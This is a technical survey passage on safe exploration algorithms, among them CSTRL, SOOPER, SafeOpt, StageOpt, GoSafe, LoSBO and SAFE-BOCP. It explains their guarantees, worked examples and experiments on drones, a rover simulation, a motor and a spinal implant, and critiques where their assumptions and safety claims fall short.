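No algorithm can guarantee a safe first episode without a policy that is already known to be safe. That policy's expected cost also has to be strictly below the limit, so that the agent has room to experiment. At the start of each episode, CSTRL, the algorithm by Li and colleagues, chooses at random between the known safe policy and an experimental one. It sets the probabilities so that the overall expected cost stays within the limit even if the experimental policy has the highest expected cost consistent with the data.

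Suppose the limit is 10 and the experimental policy might cost as much as 14. If the safe policy costs 6, the agent can run the experimental policy in half of the episodes, because the average of 6 and 14 is 10. If the safe policy costs 9, the agent can experiment in only one episode in five, and if it costs 9.9, in only one episode in 41. If the safe policy costs exactly 10, the agent can't experiment at all.

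The example also shows a weakness in the guarantee. Once the agent has chosen the experimental policy, the expected cost of that episode may be as high as 14. "Zero violation for every policy" is true only if the random choice counts as part of the policy.

A small margin slows learning in all of these methods. The main term in DOPE's regret bound is proportional to 1/margin, where the margin is the baseline policy's. CSTRL's bound on how far the final policy is from the best one contains a term proportional to 1/margin². The 1/margin⁴ in LB-SGD uses the current policy's margin, so a large margin at the start does not help once the policy is close to the limit.

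Li and colleagues also consider a learner that knows a safe policy but not its cost. The learner runs this policy repeatedly until it has a reliable estimate of the margin. With episodes of 100 steps, costs of at most 1 per step, a margin of 10, a planned run of a million episodes and δ = 0.05, their stopping rule ends this phase after about 8,200 episodes. A margin of 5 requires about four times as many. If the learner does not know a safe policy either, it has to find one by experiment. The total violation is then no longer zero, but it stays below a constant however long the run lasts.

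CSTRL handles problems with several objectives, such as speed and energy use. The user states how much each objective matters, and the algorithm looks for a safe policy that no other safe policy beats on one objective without doing worse on another. A variant explores before the user states a preference, then computes a safe policy for any preference without exploring further. Li and colleagues also cover limits on single steps, but these limit only the expected cost of a step, which is weaker than requiring every action to be safe.

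### Prior policies and plausible models

The algorithms that compute a new policy by counting visits to each state do not scale to robots, whose states vary continuously. Two methods from ETH Zurich instead learn a model of the robot's dynamics and estimate its uncertainty.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old data. Before each action, its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost of the episode so far to a pessimistic prediction of the cost still to come. The prediction assumes that the agent takes that action and the cautious policy then takes over. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy acts instead. With a limit of 10 and a cost of 4 so far, SOOPER allows an action with a predicted further cost of 5 but not one with 6.5. This is a worked-out version of the trusted policy oversight that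 Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016.

The agent practises inside its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to step in. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from that point, so it learns to avoid interventions only where it can earn more by itself.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode, and that the average regret tends to zero. The proof assumes Lipschitz constants and an RKHS norm bound. It also assumes that, starting from any state, the cautious policy would incur no more cost than the best safe policy, even in states the cautious policy would never enter by itself. A policy from a simulator may not meet this condition.

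*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws plausible models from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is within a slightly tightened limit in every sampled model. This works if at least one of these models is close enough to the real system. Given enough samples, every accepted policy is safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The method also needs a starting policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a margin Δ in all the models that are plausible at the outset. A smaller Δ requires a sampled model closer to the real system, and so more samples. Because the sampled models are simulated, this takes more computation instead of more experience.

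For a system with ten state variables, an RKHS bound of 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires at least 1.5 billion models, but Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer are enough in practice. They do show that using more than one helps. In two simulated balancing tasks, a version that checked only the average model exceeded the cost limit, while the full method stayed within it.

To explore, the algorithm must choose policies that visit states where the model is uncertain enough. It stops learning when no safe policy meets this requirement. The final policy is then close to the best one the agent could have reached by changing its policy gradually without leaving the safe region. The algorithm may miss a better policy if one lies on the far side of an unsafe region.

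Both groups tested their methods on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy over five repetitions and kept the cost within the limit throughout. The method by Vignola and colleagues also improved on its starting policy and stayed safe over three repetitions.

These experiments are encouraging because most work on safe exploration is tested only in simulation. However, both experiments replaced the models used in the proofs with ensembles of neural networks, whose disagreement gives a rough measure of uncertainty, so the theorems do not apply to the car. The number of repetitions is also small. Even if all five runs were free of violations, a method that violates the constraints in 45% of runs would produce five clean runs one time in twenty.

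### Safe states at lower computational cost

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, because update time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. This is a problem for a rover with a small onboard computer. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) estimate a state's safety from a weighted average of the measurements within a fixed distance λ. The agent keeps a few running totals for each state, and a new measurement changes only the totals for nearby states, so an update takes the same time however many measurements came before.

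The error bars have two parts. One is Lλ, where L is the Lipschitz constant, because neighbouring places may differ by that much. The other comes from measurement noise and shrinks as data accumulate. The algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, then certifies states much as SafeMDP does and enters only those from which it can return. The guarantee applies at every step, so with probability at least 1 − δ the agent never enters an unsafe state. This guarantee requires known transitions, a correct L and a safe set of starting states, but not an RKHS norm bound.

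Murali and colleagues tested CoLSafe-MDP in simulation on a map of Martian terrain, with slopes above 29 degrees marked as unsafe. Exploration took 0.8 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.7 for an earlier Gaussian-process method. The agent entered no unsafe states with CoLSafe-MDP and one with the earlier method. They also report that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 states as safe and the earlier method 674. The figure of 1,979 cannot be right for the map they describe, which has 40 × 40 = 1,600 squares, about a sixth of them unsafe. The saving in computing time does not depend on that count, but it comes with wider error bars, so the agent needs more measurements to expand its safe set.

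## SafeOpt (2015) and testing only settings certified as safe

SafeMDP took its safe set from SafeOpt, which deals with the simpler problem of tuning a machine. An engineer can try settings in any order, but each trial is expensive, and no trial may give a result below a threshold h.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* introduced SafeOpt, a form of *Bayesian optimisation*, which uses a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to choose each trial. A standard method, GP-UCB, always tries the setting whose error bars reach highest. Error bars are widest far from earlier trials, so GP-UCB takes its biggest risks when it has the least data. If it is restricted to settings certified as safe, it may get stuck, because it can pass over a mediocre setting at the edge of the safe set even when testing that setting would show that better ones beyond it are safe.

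### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt chooses from a finite list of settings and starts with a *seed set* of one or more settings known to be safe. In the original version, a single function f measures both performance and safety, so a setting is unsafe if it performs too badly.

At the start of each round, the Gaussian process gives every setting x an interval that should contain f(x). SafeOpt intersects this interval with all the earlier ones for x, so the lower end l(x) never falls and the upper end u(x) never rises.

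The safe set grows outwards from the settings already in it. If x is one of them, SafeOpt certifies any setting x′ for which

l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

SafeMDP applies the same rule to states. A certified setting is a *possible maximiser* if its u(x) is at least the highest l in the safe set, since it might then be the best setting. It is an *expander* if a favourable result there would certify a new setting, that is, if u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one uncertified x′.

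SafeOpt tests whichever possible maximiser or expander has the widest interval, then updates the Gaussian process and repeats. It skips certified settings that can neither be the best nor help to certify others. The user can stop once none of these intervals is wider than a chosen accuracy ε. SafeOpt then recommends the setting with the highest lower bound l.

### An example with one dial

Suppose a machine has one dial that runs from 0 to 3, with h = 1 and L = 2. Tests at x = 0 have shown that f(0) is between 2 and 2.4. Since f can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, it cannot drop below 1 until x is past 0.5, so SafeOpt certifies every setting up to 0.5.

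At x = 0.5, the Gaussian process puts f between 1.1 and 2.9. This setting is a possible maximiser because 2.9 is above the lower bound of 2 at x = 0. It is also an expander because a value of 2.9 there would certify settings up to 0.5 + 1.9/2 = 1.45. If no other candidate has a wider interval, SafeOpt tests x = 0.5. Suppose the tests narrow the interval to between 1.6 and 1.9. The new lower bound extends the safe set by (1.6 − 1)/2 = 0.3, to 0.8. The setting 0.5 is no longer a possible maximiser because its upper bound of 1.9 is below the lower bound of 2 at x = 0.

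Now suppose the true function falls steadily from 2.2 at x = 0 to 0.6 at x = 1.6, then rises to 1 at x = 2 and 3 at x = 3. Settings between 1.2 and 2 are unsafe. Each round of tests at the edge of the safe set certifies part of the remaining distance to 1.2, but never anything beyond it. If the tests can determine f only to within 0.1, the safe set stops growing at about 1.1. SafeOpt eventually recommends x = 0, with a value of 2.2, and never finds the value of 3 at x = 3.

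With a single dial, even a very narrow valley has this effect, because any certificate that reached across it would also cover the unsafe settings in between. With two or more dials, SafeOpt can sometimes go around the valley.

### The theorem

Because of such valleys, the theorem does not promise the best setting overall. It compares SafeOpt with the best setting that a cautious explorer could reach. Start with the seed set S₀, and add every setting x for which some x′ already in the set satisfies

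f(x′) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

Repeating this step until it adds nothing new gives the *ε-reachable set*. A method that relies on the Lipschitz constant and estimates f only to within ε cannot certify any setting outside this set as safe.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, two things are both true. Every setting that SafeOpt tests, from the first round onwards, has f(x) ≥ h. And from round t\* onwards, the value of the recommended setting is within ε of the best value in the ε-reachable set. Here t\* is the smallest whole number for which

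t\* / (βγ) ≥ C(N + 1)/ε², with C = 8/log(1 + 1/s²)

N is the number of settings that an explorer with perfect measurements could reach, and s is a limit on the measurement noise. The information gain γ, which also appears in SafeMDP's error bars, grows slowly for smooth functions, because each measurement also reveals a lot about neighbouring settings. The theorem requires all of the following:

- The list of settings is finite.
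- The seed set contains at least one setting, and every setting in it is safe.
- f never changes faster than L allows, and the user knows L.
- The squared RKHS norm of f, for the kernel that the user has chosen, is at most a known number B. (A *kernel* is the formula by which a Gaussian process judges how similar two settings are.)
- The noise averages zero whatever has happened before, and never exceeds s.
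- The error bars use the same formula for β as in SafeMDP.

The problem setting also assumes that f does not change over time, so it does not strictly cover a machine that wears out or a patient who recovers.

The formulas are extremely cautious. With B = 1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the error bars in round 30 extend almost 900 standard deviations in each direction. If N is 1,000, ε and s are both 0.1, and γ stays at 10, t\* is more than 200 trillion. The theorem's guarantee of finding a good setting is therefore no help in planning an experiment. Its safety guarantee applies from the first trial, but finding new settings in a reasonable time takes much narrower error bars than the theorem requires.

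### Films and recorded stimulations

The first experiments were simulations with 100 random functions and 100 starting points for each. On average, SafeOpt found better settings than GP-UCB restricted to certified settings, and the restricted GP-UCB sometimes stopped expanding the certified set too early.

In another test, the algorithms recommended films using ratings by 943 people. A recommendation was unsafe if the person had rated the film below the average of all ratings. For someone who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, SafeOpt's first four recommendations were *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all safe. Unrestricted GP-UCB's fourth recommendation was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which was unsafe. Across all users, SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe recommendations.

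The third test used records of 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal-cord injuries. The aim was to find electrode configurations that produced strong muscle activity without testing any that produced too weak a response. GP-UCB soon chose unsafe configurations, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

### Thirty flights of a quadrotor

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) made what they describe as the first application of safe Bayesian optimisation to a real robot, a small commercial quadrotor called the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. Its controller corrected the drone's position along one axis using two numbers, or *gains*, which set how strongly it reacted to position error and to speed. On each flight the drone had to move one metre sideways, and a score combined its errors and control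 effort over five seconds.

SafeOpt chose from 10,000 pairs of gains, some of which were certain to cause a crash. It started from a stable but sluggish pair. The safety threshold applied to the score, on the reasoning that an unstable drone would score much worse than a stable one. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the threshold cannot equal the starting pair's own score, since SafeOpt could not then certify any neighbour. (Their printed formula puts the starting pair slightly below the threshold, which is probably a slip.)

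They dropped the Lipschitz constant, which is hard to know in practice, and certified a setting whenever its own error bars, which extended two standard deviations each way, were entirely above the threshold. To find expanders, they added an imaginary measurement at the top of a setting's error bars and checked whether the updated model would certify any new settings.

None of the settings SafeOpt tried in 30 flights scored below the threshold. The first few flights used gains very close to the starting pair, the next ones tried gains farther away to expand the safe set, and the last ones stayed close to the best pair. The final controller was fast and smooth. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with the gains farthest from the starting pair, which make the drone unstable.

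This was a demanding test because a bad choice could have crashed the drone. However, the paper reports only one run of 30 flights, which used narrower error bars than the theorem requires and omitted the theorem's Lipschitz constant. The next section covers later work on how these differences affect the safety guarantee.

### StageOpt and a patient with tetraplegia

A drone's score can also indicate whether it is safe, but a medical treatment can be both effective and painful. SafeOpt's successors therefore measure performance and safety separately. This makes it harder to choose the next test, because SafeOpt does so by comparing interval widths, and a width in units of gripping force can't be compared with one in degrees.

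*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) avoids the comparison by splitting the search into two stages. Its algorithm, StageOpt, first tests only expanders until it has mapped the safe region to the chosen accuracy, then runs GP-UCB inside that region. A doctor could use the first stage to ask only about comfort and leave effectiveness for later.

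StageOpt comes with a safety guarantee like SafeOpt's. Its error bars follow a formula that Chowdhury and Gopalan published in 2017, and extend

B + s√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)))

standard deviations each way, where B now limits the norm itself. With B = 1, s = 1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, this is about 6.3, compared with almost 900 under the earlier formula. The bound on the length of the first stage still grows with the number of reachable settings, but the bound for the second stage depends on them only through γ. In simulations, StageOpt expanded the safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner.

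Sui and colleagues then used StageOpt on a person with tetraplegia, paralysis of all four limbs. An implant with 32 electrodes stimulated the spinal cord to help the patient grip. The team ran 564 trials over ten weeks. A version of StageOpt that learns from preferences chose the electrode pattern, and the team exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes.

StageOpt chose no unsafe patterns. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400, its patterns clearly outperformed the physician's best choice.

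The result shows that the method is practical for a long course of treatment, but there was only one patient and no control. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes the patient's condition and response do not improve over time. If the patient recovered some function over the ten weeks, that could explain part of the method's late advantage over the physician's choice.

### Crossing an unsafe valley

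SafeOpt cannot cross a region of unsafe settings to reach safe ones beyond it, because it treats each trial as impossible to interrupt. But a computer can monitor a robot's movements during a trial and take over before anything goes wrong. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this to test settings that nobody has certified as safe.

GoSafe first runs SafeOpt from the robot's usual starting position. It then tries other starting positions to learn where a known controller would keep the robot safe. These controllers become backups. Finally, GoSafe tests controllers from the whole list, including those separated from the safe set by unsafe ones. If the robot nears the edge of the region where a backup is known to work, GoSafe switches to that backup. If a trial ends without a switch, GoSafe adds the new controller to the safe set and explores around it.

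This resembles the trusted policy oversight that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, except that the algorithm learns its trusted policies as it goes. Baumann and colleagues prove the same kind of safety guarantee for GoSafe as for SafeOpt. They also prove that GoSafe finds a controller within ε of the best overall, as long as the best one never takes the robot to the edge of the region covered by backups. If the best controller briefly swings further out before recovering, GoSafe would interrupt it and could miss it.

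GoSafe was tested on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a pole balanced upright at its end. SafeOpt ran for 20 trials and found the best pair of gains in the starting region. GoSafe then spent 100 trials learning when its backups would work. The backup had to take over in most of the later trials, but one trial revealed a second safe region with a slightly better pair of gains, and the pole did not fall in any of the trials.

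For comparison, Baumann and colleagues ran an algorithm that discourages failures but does not forbid them. It found an equally good controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. GoSafe avoided those failures, but took more than 100 additional trials to improve slightly on SafeOpt. It is also useful only where someone can stop a trial partway through, which is possible with a balancing pole but not with a drug a patient has already swallowed.

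### More than a few dials

The quadrotor experiment divided the range of each gain into 100 values, which gives 10,000 combinations for two gains and would give a trillion for six. *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (2022) keeps SafeOpt's definitions of maximisers and expanders but finds the next test by solving a series of optimisation problems, so it needs no grid.

Even without a grid, the number of trials also grows with the number of gains. An ordinary kernel treats two settings as similar only if they are similar in every gain. Suppose two settings agree on five gains but differ in the sixth by three *length scales* (a length scale is roughly the distance over which the function changes noticeably). With a common kernel, their similarity is e^(−4.5), or about 0.01, so we learn almost nothing about one from testing the other.

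An *additive* kernel instead sums separate terms for single gains or small groups of gains. With one equally weighted term per gain, the similarity in this example is (5 + 0.01)/6, or about 0.84. Each test then provides information about a much larger part of the space. But if the gains interact in ways the kernel leaves out, the model's uncertainty estimates will be too low for untried combinations.

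Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, used such a kernel to tune an electric motor with three linked controllers and six gains. Their algorithm, SafeCtrlBO, has two stages like StageOpt. It replaces the slow search for expanders with a simpler rule of testing the most uncertain setting at the edge of the safe set, which reduced the computing time per trial from about 48 seconds to 28. This rule is equivalent to a search among expanders only under certain geometric conditions. Otherwise it is a rule of thumb.

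In five runs of 100 trials each, SafeCtrlBO raised the motor's performance score from 11.7 to a best value of 28.8, compared with 23.7 for a version of StageOpt designed for many dimensions. However, SafeCtrlBO's trials broke one of the thresholds 39 times. Wang and colleagues say that most of these were thresholds for acceptable performance, and they report no violations of the limit that protected the motor from excessive current. But the safety guarantee covers all thresholds equally, so if its assumptions had held, violations should have been very rare, apart from apparent ones caused by measurement noise. Wang and colleagues say that safe Bayesian optimisation should not be the only protection on a platform such as a drone, where one unsafe controller can cause a crash.

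In their theory, too, each added gain multiplies the number of trials needed to guarantee that the safe region is mapped. If each gain contributes a factor of 10, six gains require a million trials. The additive kernel used on the motor also included interactions among all six gains, which gives up much of an additive kernel's theoretical advantage.

### Exploring only where it could help

SafeOpt and StageOpt both try to map the whole safe region. Even if performance clearly rises to the right of the starting point, they will still test the left edge as long as a test there might certify more settings as safe. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, argues that using exploration as a substitute for the real goal hurts performance.

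Its algorithm, GoOSE, works alongside any optimiser that does not account for safety. The optimiser proposes a setting, and GoOSE tests it if it is in the safe set. If not, GoOSE tests certified settings that could help to certify the proposal. If it finds that no safe test could help, the optimiser proposes another setting. GoOSE therefore leaves the left edge unexplored unless the optimiser proposes a setting there.

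*Transductive* sampling applies the same idea to choosing each measurement. The user or the algorithm picks target settings, such as uncertified ones that might be the best. The algorithm then tests the certified setting expected to reduce uncertainty about those targets most. An expander with very wide error bars can be a poor choice by this standard if it is far from every target.

### Counting the cost of every trial

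SafeOpt's theorem concerns the setting it finally recommends. An engineer tuning a drone may care only about that, but a patient also cares about the quality of each treatment along the way. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, therefore measure regret over all T trials:

R = Σ (f(x\*) − f(x_t))

Here x\* is the best setting whose safety value is at least h + ε. Their algorithm, SGP-UCB, starts with T′ random trials from the seed set. It then always chooses the certified setting whose error bars for performance reach highest. With high probability every trial is safe, and the regret is at most about

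b·T′ + √(C·T·β·γ)

where b is an upper limit on how much f can vary between settings and C is a constant. The first term is the cost of the random phase, and T′ grows as 1/ε², so halving the margin ε makes the phase four times as long. For common kernels the second term grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per trial tends to zero. Amani and colleagues describe this as the first such bound for the problem.

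The analysis compares SGP-UCB's choices with the best safe setting anywhere, even one separated from the starting settings by unsafe ones. This is possible because SGP-UCB does not need a Lipschitz constant and does not certify settings by working outwards. If the safety function is known to be linear, for instance, a few trials in one small region are enough to estimate it everywhere.

The drawback is a larger seed set. A linear safety function of n variables needs about n suitably different safe settings at the start. With a common kernel for smooth functions, the number is about (n + log(T/ε))ⁿ, ignoring constant factors. In the paper's simulations, with n = 2, T = 500 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 160 safe settings, more than the 100 settings available.

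In simulations, SGP-UCB had lower regret than SafeOpt and StageOpt when the seed set was large but did badly when it was small. StageOpt did well with seed sets of intermediate size. A version of SGP-UCB that skipped the random phase had almost constant regret per trial, because it never expanded its safe set properly. Amani and colleagues had to tune the length of the random phase by experiment, since the constants in all the published bounds were too loose to show which algorithm would do best.

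## The 2024 examination of SafeOpt's safety guarantee

The quadrotor and the simulated Mars rover both stayed safe with error bars much narrower than the theorems require. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) compared SafeOpt's theorem with the programs people run to find out whether such shortcuts matter. It found that the programs use error bars with no theoretical support, and that valid error bars depend on a number users cannot know. SafeOpt also needs a finite list of settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters.

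SafeOpt is meant for cases where even one unsafe trial is unacceptable, so the user has to get every parameter right before the first trial. A user whose robot can survive a few crashes could instead widen the error bars until crashes become rare.

### Two standard deviations

Here β is the number of standard deviations that SafeOpt's error bars extend each way. (Some papers write √β for this number.) The safety proof needs the error bars to contain the true function at every setting and in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ. Fiedler and colleagues give a formula for β that achieves this, based on results in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis:

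β = B + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

B is the assumed limit on the function's RKHS norm, R limits the size of the noise, and λ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes. K is a matrix of similarities between the settings tried so far, and I is the identity matrix. The determinant, det, can be calculated directly from the trials, whereas the information gain γ in earlier formulas requires a search over all the trials that might have taken place.

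With B = 10, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, β is about 14.3 after one trial. Programmers normally use a small constant instead. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 for the quadrotor, Baumann and colleagues used 3 for GoSafe, and a later extension of GoSafe used 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation with a theoretically valid β. The formula always gives a β larger than B, so a β of 2 can be theoretically valid only if B is less than 2.

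To measure the effect, they generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10, and 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements for each function. With β = 2, the error bars failed to contain the whole function in about 27% of cases. The rate varied so much between functions that the error bars must have failed almost always for some and hardly ever for others.

A function that leaves the error bars does not always cause an unsafe trial, because it may do so where its values are well above the threshold. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. When β was 2, an unsafe trial occurred in 3.95% of all runs and in 28.62% of runs on the worst function.

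The proposed repair, *Real-β-SafeOpt*, recalculates β from the formula in every round and otherwise leaves SafeOpt unchanged. With the correct norm and δ = 0.01, it made no unsafe trials in any run.

### A norm that users cannot know

Real-β-SafeOpt still needs B, an upper limit on the function's RKHS norm. For many common kernels, this norm is a kind of total energy that gives rapid oscillations the most weight. There are many exact expressions for it, but Fiedler and colleagues found no way to derive an upper limit from what an engineer could realistically know about a machine. The numerical methods they reviewed give only lower limits, and even those require exact function values. The norm also depends on the kernel, and it may not be finite if the kernel has the wrong length scale. In one test with a length scale four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt made unsafe trials.

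The table shows what happened when B was wrong. The true norm was 10. "Never started" is the share of runs in which exploration did not start, and "performance" is how far the value of the final recommendation rose from the safety threshold towards the best possible value. The last row is for LoSBO, an algorithm that does not use B.

| Algorithm | Runs with an unsafe trial | Same, worst function | Never started | Performance |
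|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The theorem is supposed to hold for each function separately. With B = 2.5 and δ = 0.01, the average failure rate was 0.859%, but the rate on the worst function was more than 13 times the permitted 1%. Larger guesses for B are more cautious, but doubling B from 10 to 20 left more than two-thirds of runs stuck at the start. Users also have no way to tell whether a guess is cautious enough.

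In the table, the constant 2 gave better final settings than the valid β and most of its runs were safe, which may explain its popularity. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt as people use it is "cautious" and does not enforce a hard safety constraint. The quadrotor's 30 flights without a violation are consistent with this conclusion, because a method that fails in 4% of runs would usually achieve the same record.

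### Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the Gaussian process out of the safety decision altogether. *Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation*, or LoSBO, starts from a safe seed set, as SafeOpt does. After a trial at x gives the reading y, it certifies every setting x′ for which

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

Here E is the largest possible measurement error. The true value at x is at least y − E, so the value at x′ is at least h. If L and E are correct, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

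Suppose a dial has h = 1, L = 2 and E = 0.1, and a trial at 0.5 gives a reading of 1.8. The true value there is at least 1.7, so LoSBO certifies settings up to 0.5 + (1.7 − 1)/2 = 0.85 as safe.

LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which certified setting to test next. A wrong kernel or a small β can therefore make the search inefficient but not unsafe, and users can adjust both during a run. Fiedler and colleagues set β = 2. LoSBO found better settings than Real-β-SafeOpt even when Real-β-SafeOpt had the correct norm, probably because LoSBO can use overoptimistic estimates to choose where to look without compromising safety.

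Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO has no theorem about how good its final setting will be. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores poorly on some functions, though they found no such functions in their experiments. LoSBO certifies settings from single readings instead of averages, so if E is much larger than the real noise, it may not be able to certify anything new even from the most favourable reading, however often the user repeats the trial.

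The experiments hardly tested this, because the noise never exceeded 0.01 and E was only twice that. The researchers also set L just 10% above the steepest slope, which they had measured on the complete function. Their tests with incorrect assumptions changed the kernel or its length scale, but not L or E. The results are good evidence that LoSBO can search efficiently when L and E are nearly exact, but they do not show how it performs with the rougher values an engineer would have.

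### Searching without a grid

SafeOpt and LoSBO have to check every setting on a list to find the possible maximisers and expanders. *LoS-GP-UCB*, the version of LoSBO for more dials, does not need this list. Each reading certifies a ball of settings around the one tested, with radius (y − E − h)/L, so the safe set is a union of balls. The algorithm searches each ball for the setting with the highest upper error bar, using local search from several starting points, and then tests the best setting from any ball. The searches are independent, so they can run in parallel.

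The safety argument for LoS-GP-UCB is the same as for LoSBO. Unlike LoSBO, it does not deliberately try to expand the safe set, an omission that had caused trouble for the restricted GP-UCB in the original SafeOpt experiments. In tests with one input variable, LoS-GP-UCB did only slightly worse than LoSBO and still beat Real-β-SafeOpt.

Fiedler and colleagues also ran the method on standard test functions with two and six inputs and on a bell-shaped function with ten. They compared it only with random search, and they again measured L on the function itself. These tests show that the method can run with ten inputs, but not that it is better than other safe methods designed for many inputs.

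### Is a Lipschitz constant easier to know?

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) argues for LoSBO on the grounds that engineers understand its assumptions. L is a limit on how sensitive the machine is to its settings, and E is a limit on measurement error. Control engineers already use both, and can derive L from physics or a detailed simulation. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that users have to judge in each case whether the assumptions hold.

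The argument is most convincing when the safety function is a physical quantity, such as a temperature, but in controller tuning it is often a score. For the quadrotor, L would have to limit how fast the flight score changes with the controller's gains, even near gains that make the drone unstable, where the score may drop suddenly. A simulator can be used to estimate L, but simulators may be least accurate near failure.

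Measuring the Lipschitz bound L on the real machine does not solve the problem, because those trials would already have to be safe. They could show that a proposed L is too small, but not that it is large enough, since the function may be steeper somewhere the user has not tried. A strict noise bound E can also be unrealistic. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so any finite E holds only with some probability, and LoSBO's safety guarantee then holds with high probability instead of certainty.

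These objections apply at least as much to the original SafeOpt theorem, which assumes a known L, bounded noise and a known B. LoSBO needs only the first two assumptions for safety. The choice is harder for users of the later variants without L, because switching to LoSBO would replace an unknown B with an unknown L.

### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers kept the RKHS norm and tried to learn it from data. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) estimates an upper bound on the norm and lets it vary by region, so that a steep part of the function does not make the algorithm equally cautious everywhere. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives statistical guarantees for such an estimate, proves that the resulting algorithm is safe, and tests it in physics simulators and on a real inverted pendulum.

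Measurements alone cannot rule out an unseen dip between them, so an estimate like this must assume something about which functions are likely. The guarantee then holds on average over possible functions. SafeOpt's original guarantee is stronger in this respect because it holds for any fixed function that satisfies the assumptions, with only the noise treated as random.

### Accepting a limited share of violations

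Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, make no assumption about the safety function, but allow a chosen share α of the trials to be unsafe. *Online conformal prediction* adjusts a model's error bars according to how often the model has been wrong. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, keeps a running score and updates it after each trial:

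new score = old score + η(e − a)

Here e is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η sets the size of the adjustment, and a is a target slightly below α. The score then determines β. If the score is 0 or less, β is 0, and the algorithm accepts the model's prediction with no safety margin. If the score is 0.95, β is about 1.96. If the score is 1 or more, β is infinite, and the algorithm tests only settings from the seed set until the score falls below 1 again.

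With 50 trials, α = 0.1, η = 2 and a starting score of 0, the target a is 1/14. If the first trial is unsafe, the score rises to about 1.86, and the next seven trials must come from the seed set.

If the user can tell exactly whether each trial was safe, the share of unsafe trials over the whole run never exceeds α. This holds in every run, for any function and any kernel, because returning to the seed set stops further violations. With noisy feedback, the algorithm also counts a trial as unsafe if its reading is only slightly above the threshold. The limit then holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise. This requires a known bound on how often large measurement errors occur, or separate noise samples to estimate one. The seed set must also be truly safe.

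In a simulation with noise-free feedback and a length scale three times too long, SafeOpt broke the 10% limit while SAFE-BOCP stayed within it. SafeOpt found better settings in that test, but only by making more unsafe trials. When the model was correct, SafeOpt made no unsafe trials and reached about 83% of the best possible value, compared with 84.5% for SAFE-BOCP.

This trade-off is reasonable for a film recommender, where five bad suggestions in 50 are acceptable, but not for a spinal implant. Setting α below 1/50 would rule out any unsafe trial in 50. Without knowledge of the function, however, an algorithm can guarantee that only by staying in the seed set.

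### Sampling the noise

Real measurement noise can include occasional large errors or get worse at some settings, and the usual formulas for β do not allow for either. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) assumes instead that the user can draw random samples of the noise. This allows more kinds of noise, but the user has to specify one distribution, whereas the usual assumption covers a family of distributions within a known limit R. *Scenario programming* uses random samples to find a limit that the next, unseen case will probably satisfy. For each trial, the paper's algorithm draws enough samples, takes the largest error among them as a limit on the real error, and uses these limits to calculate β.

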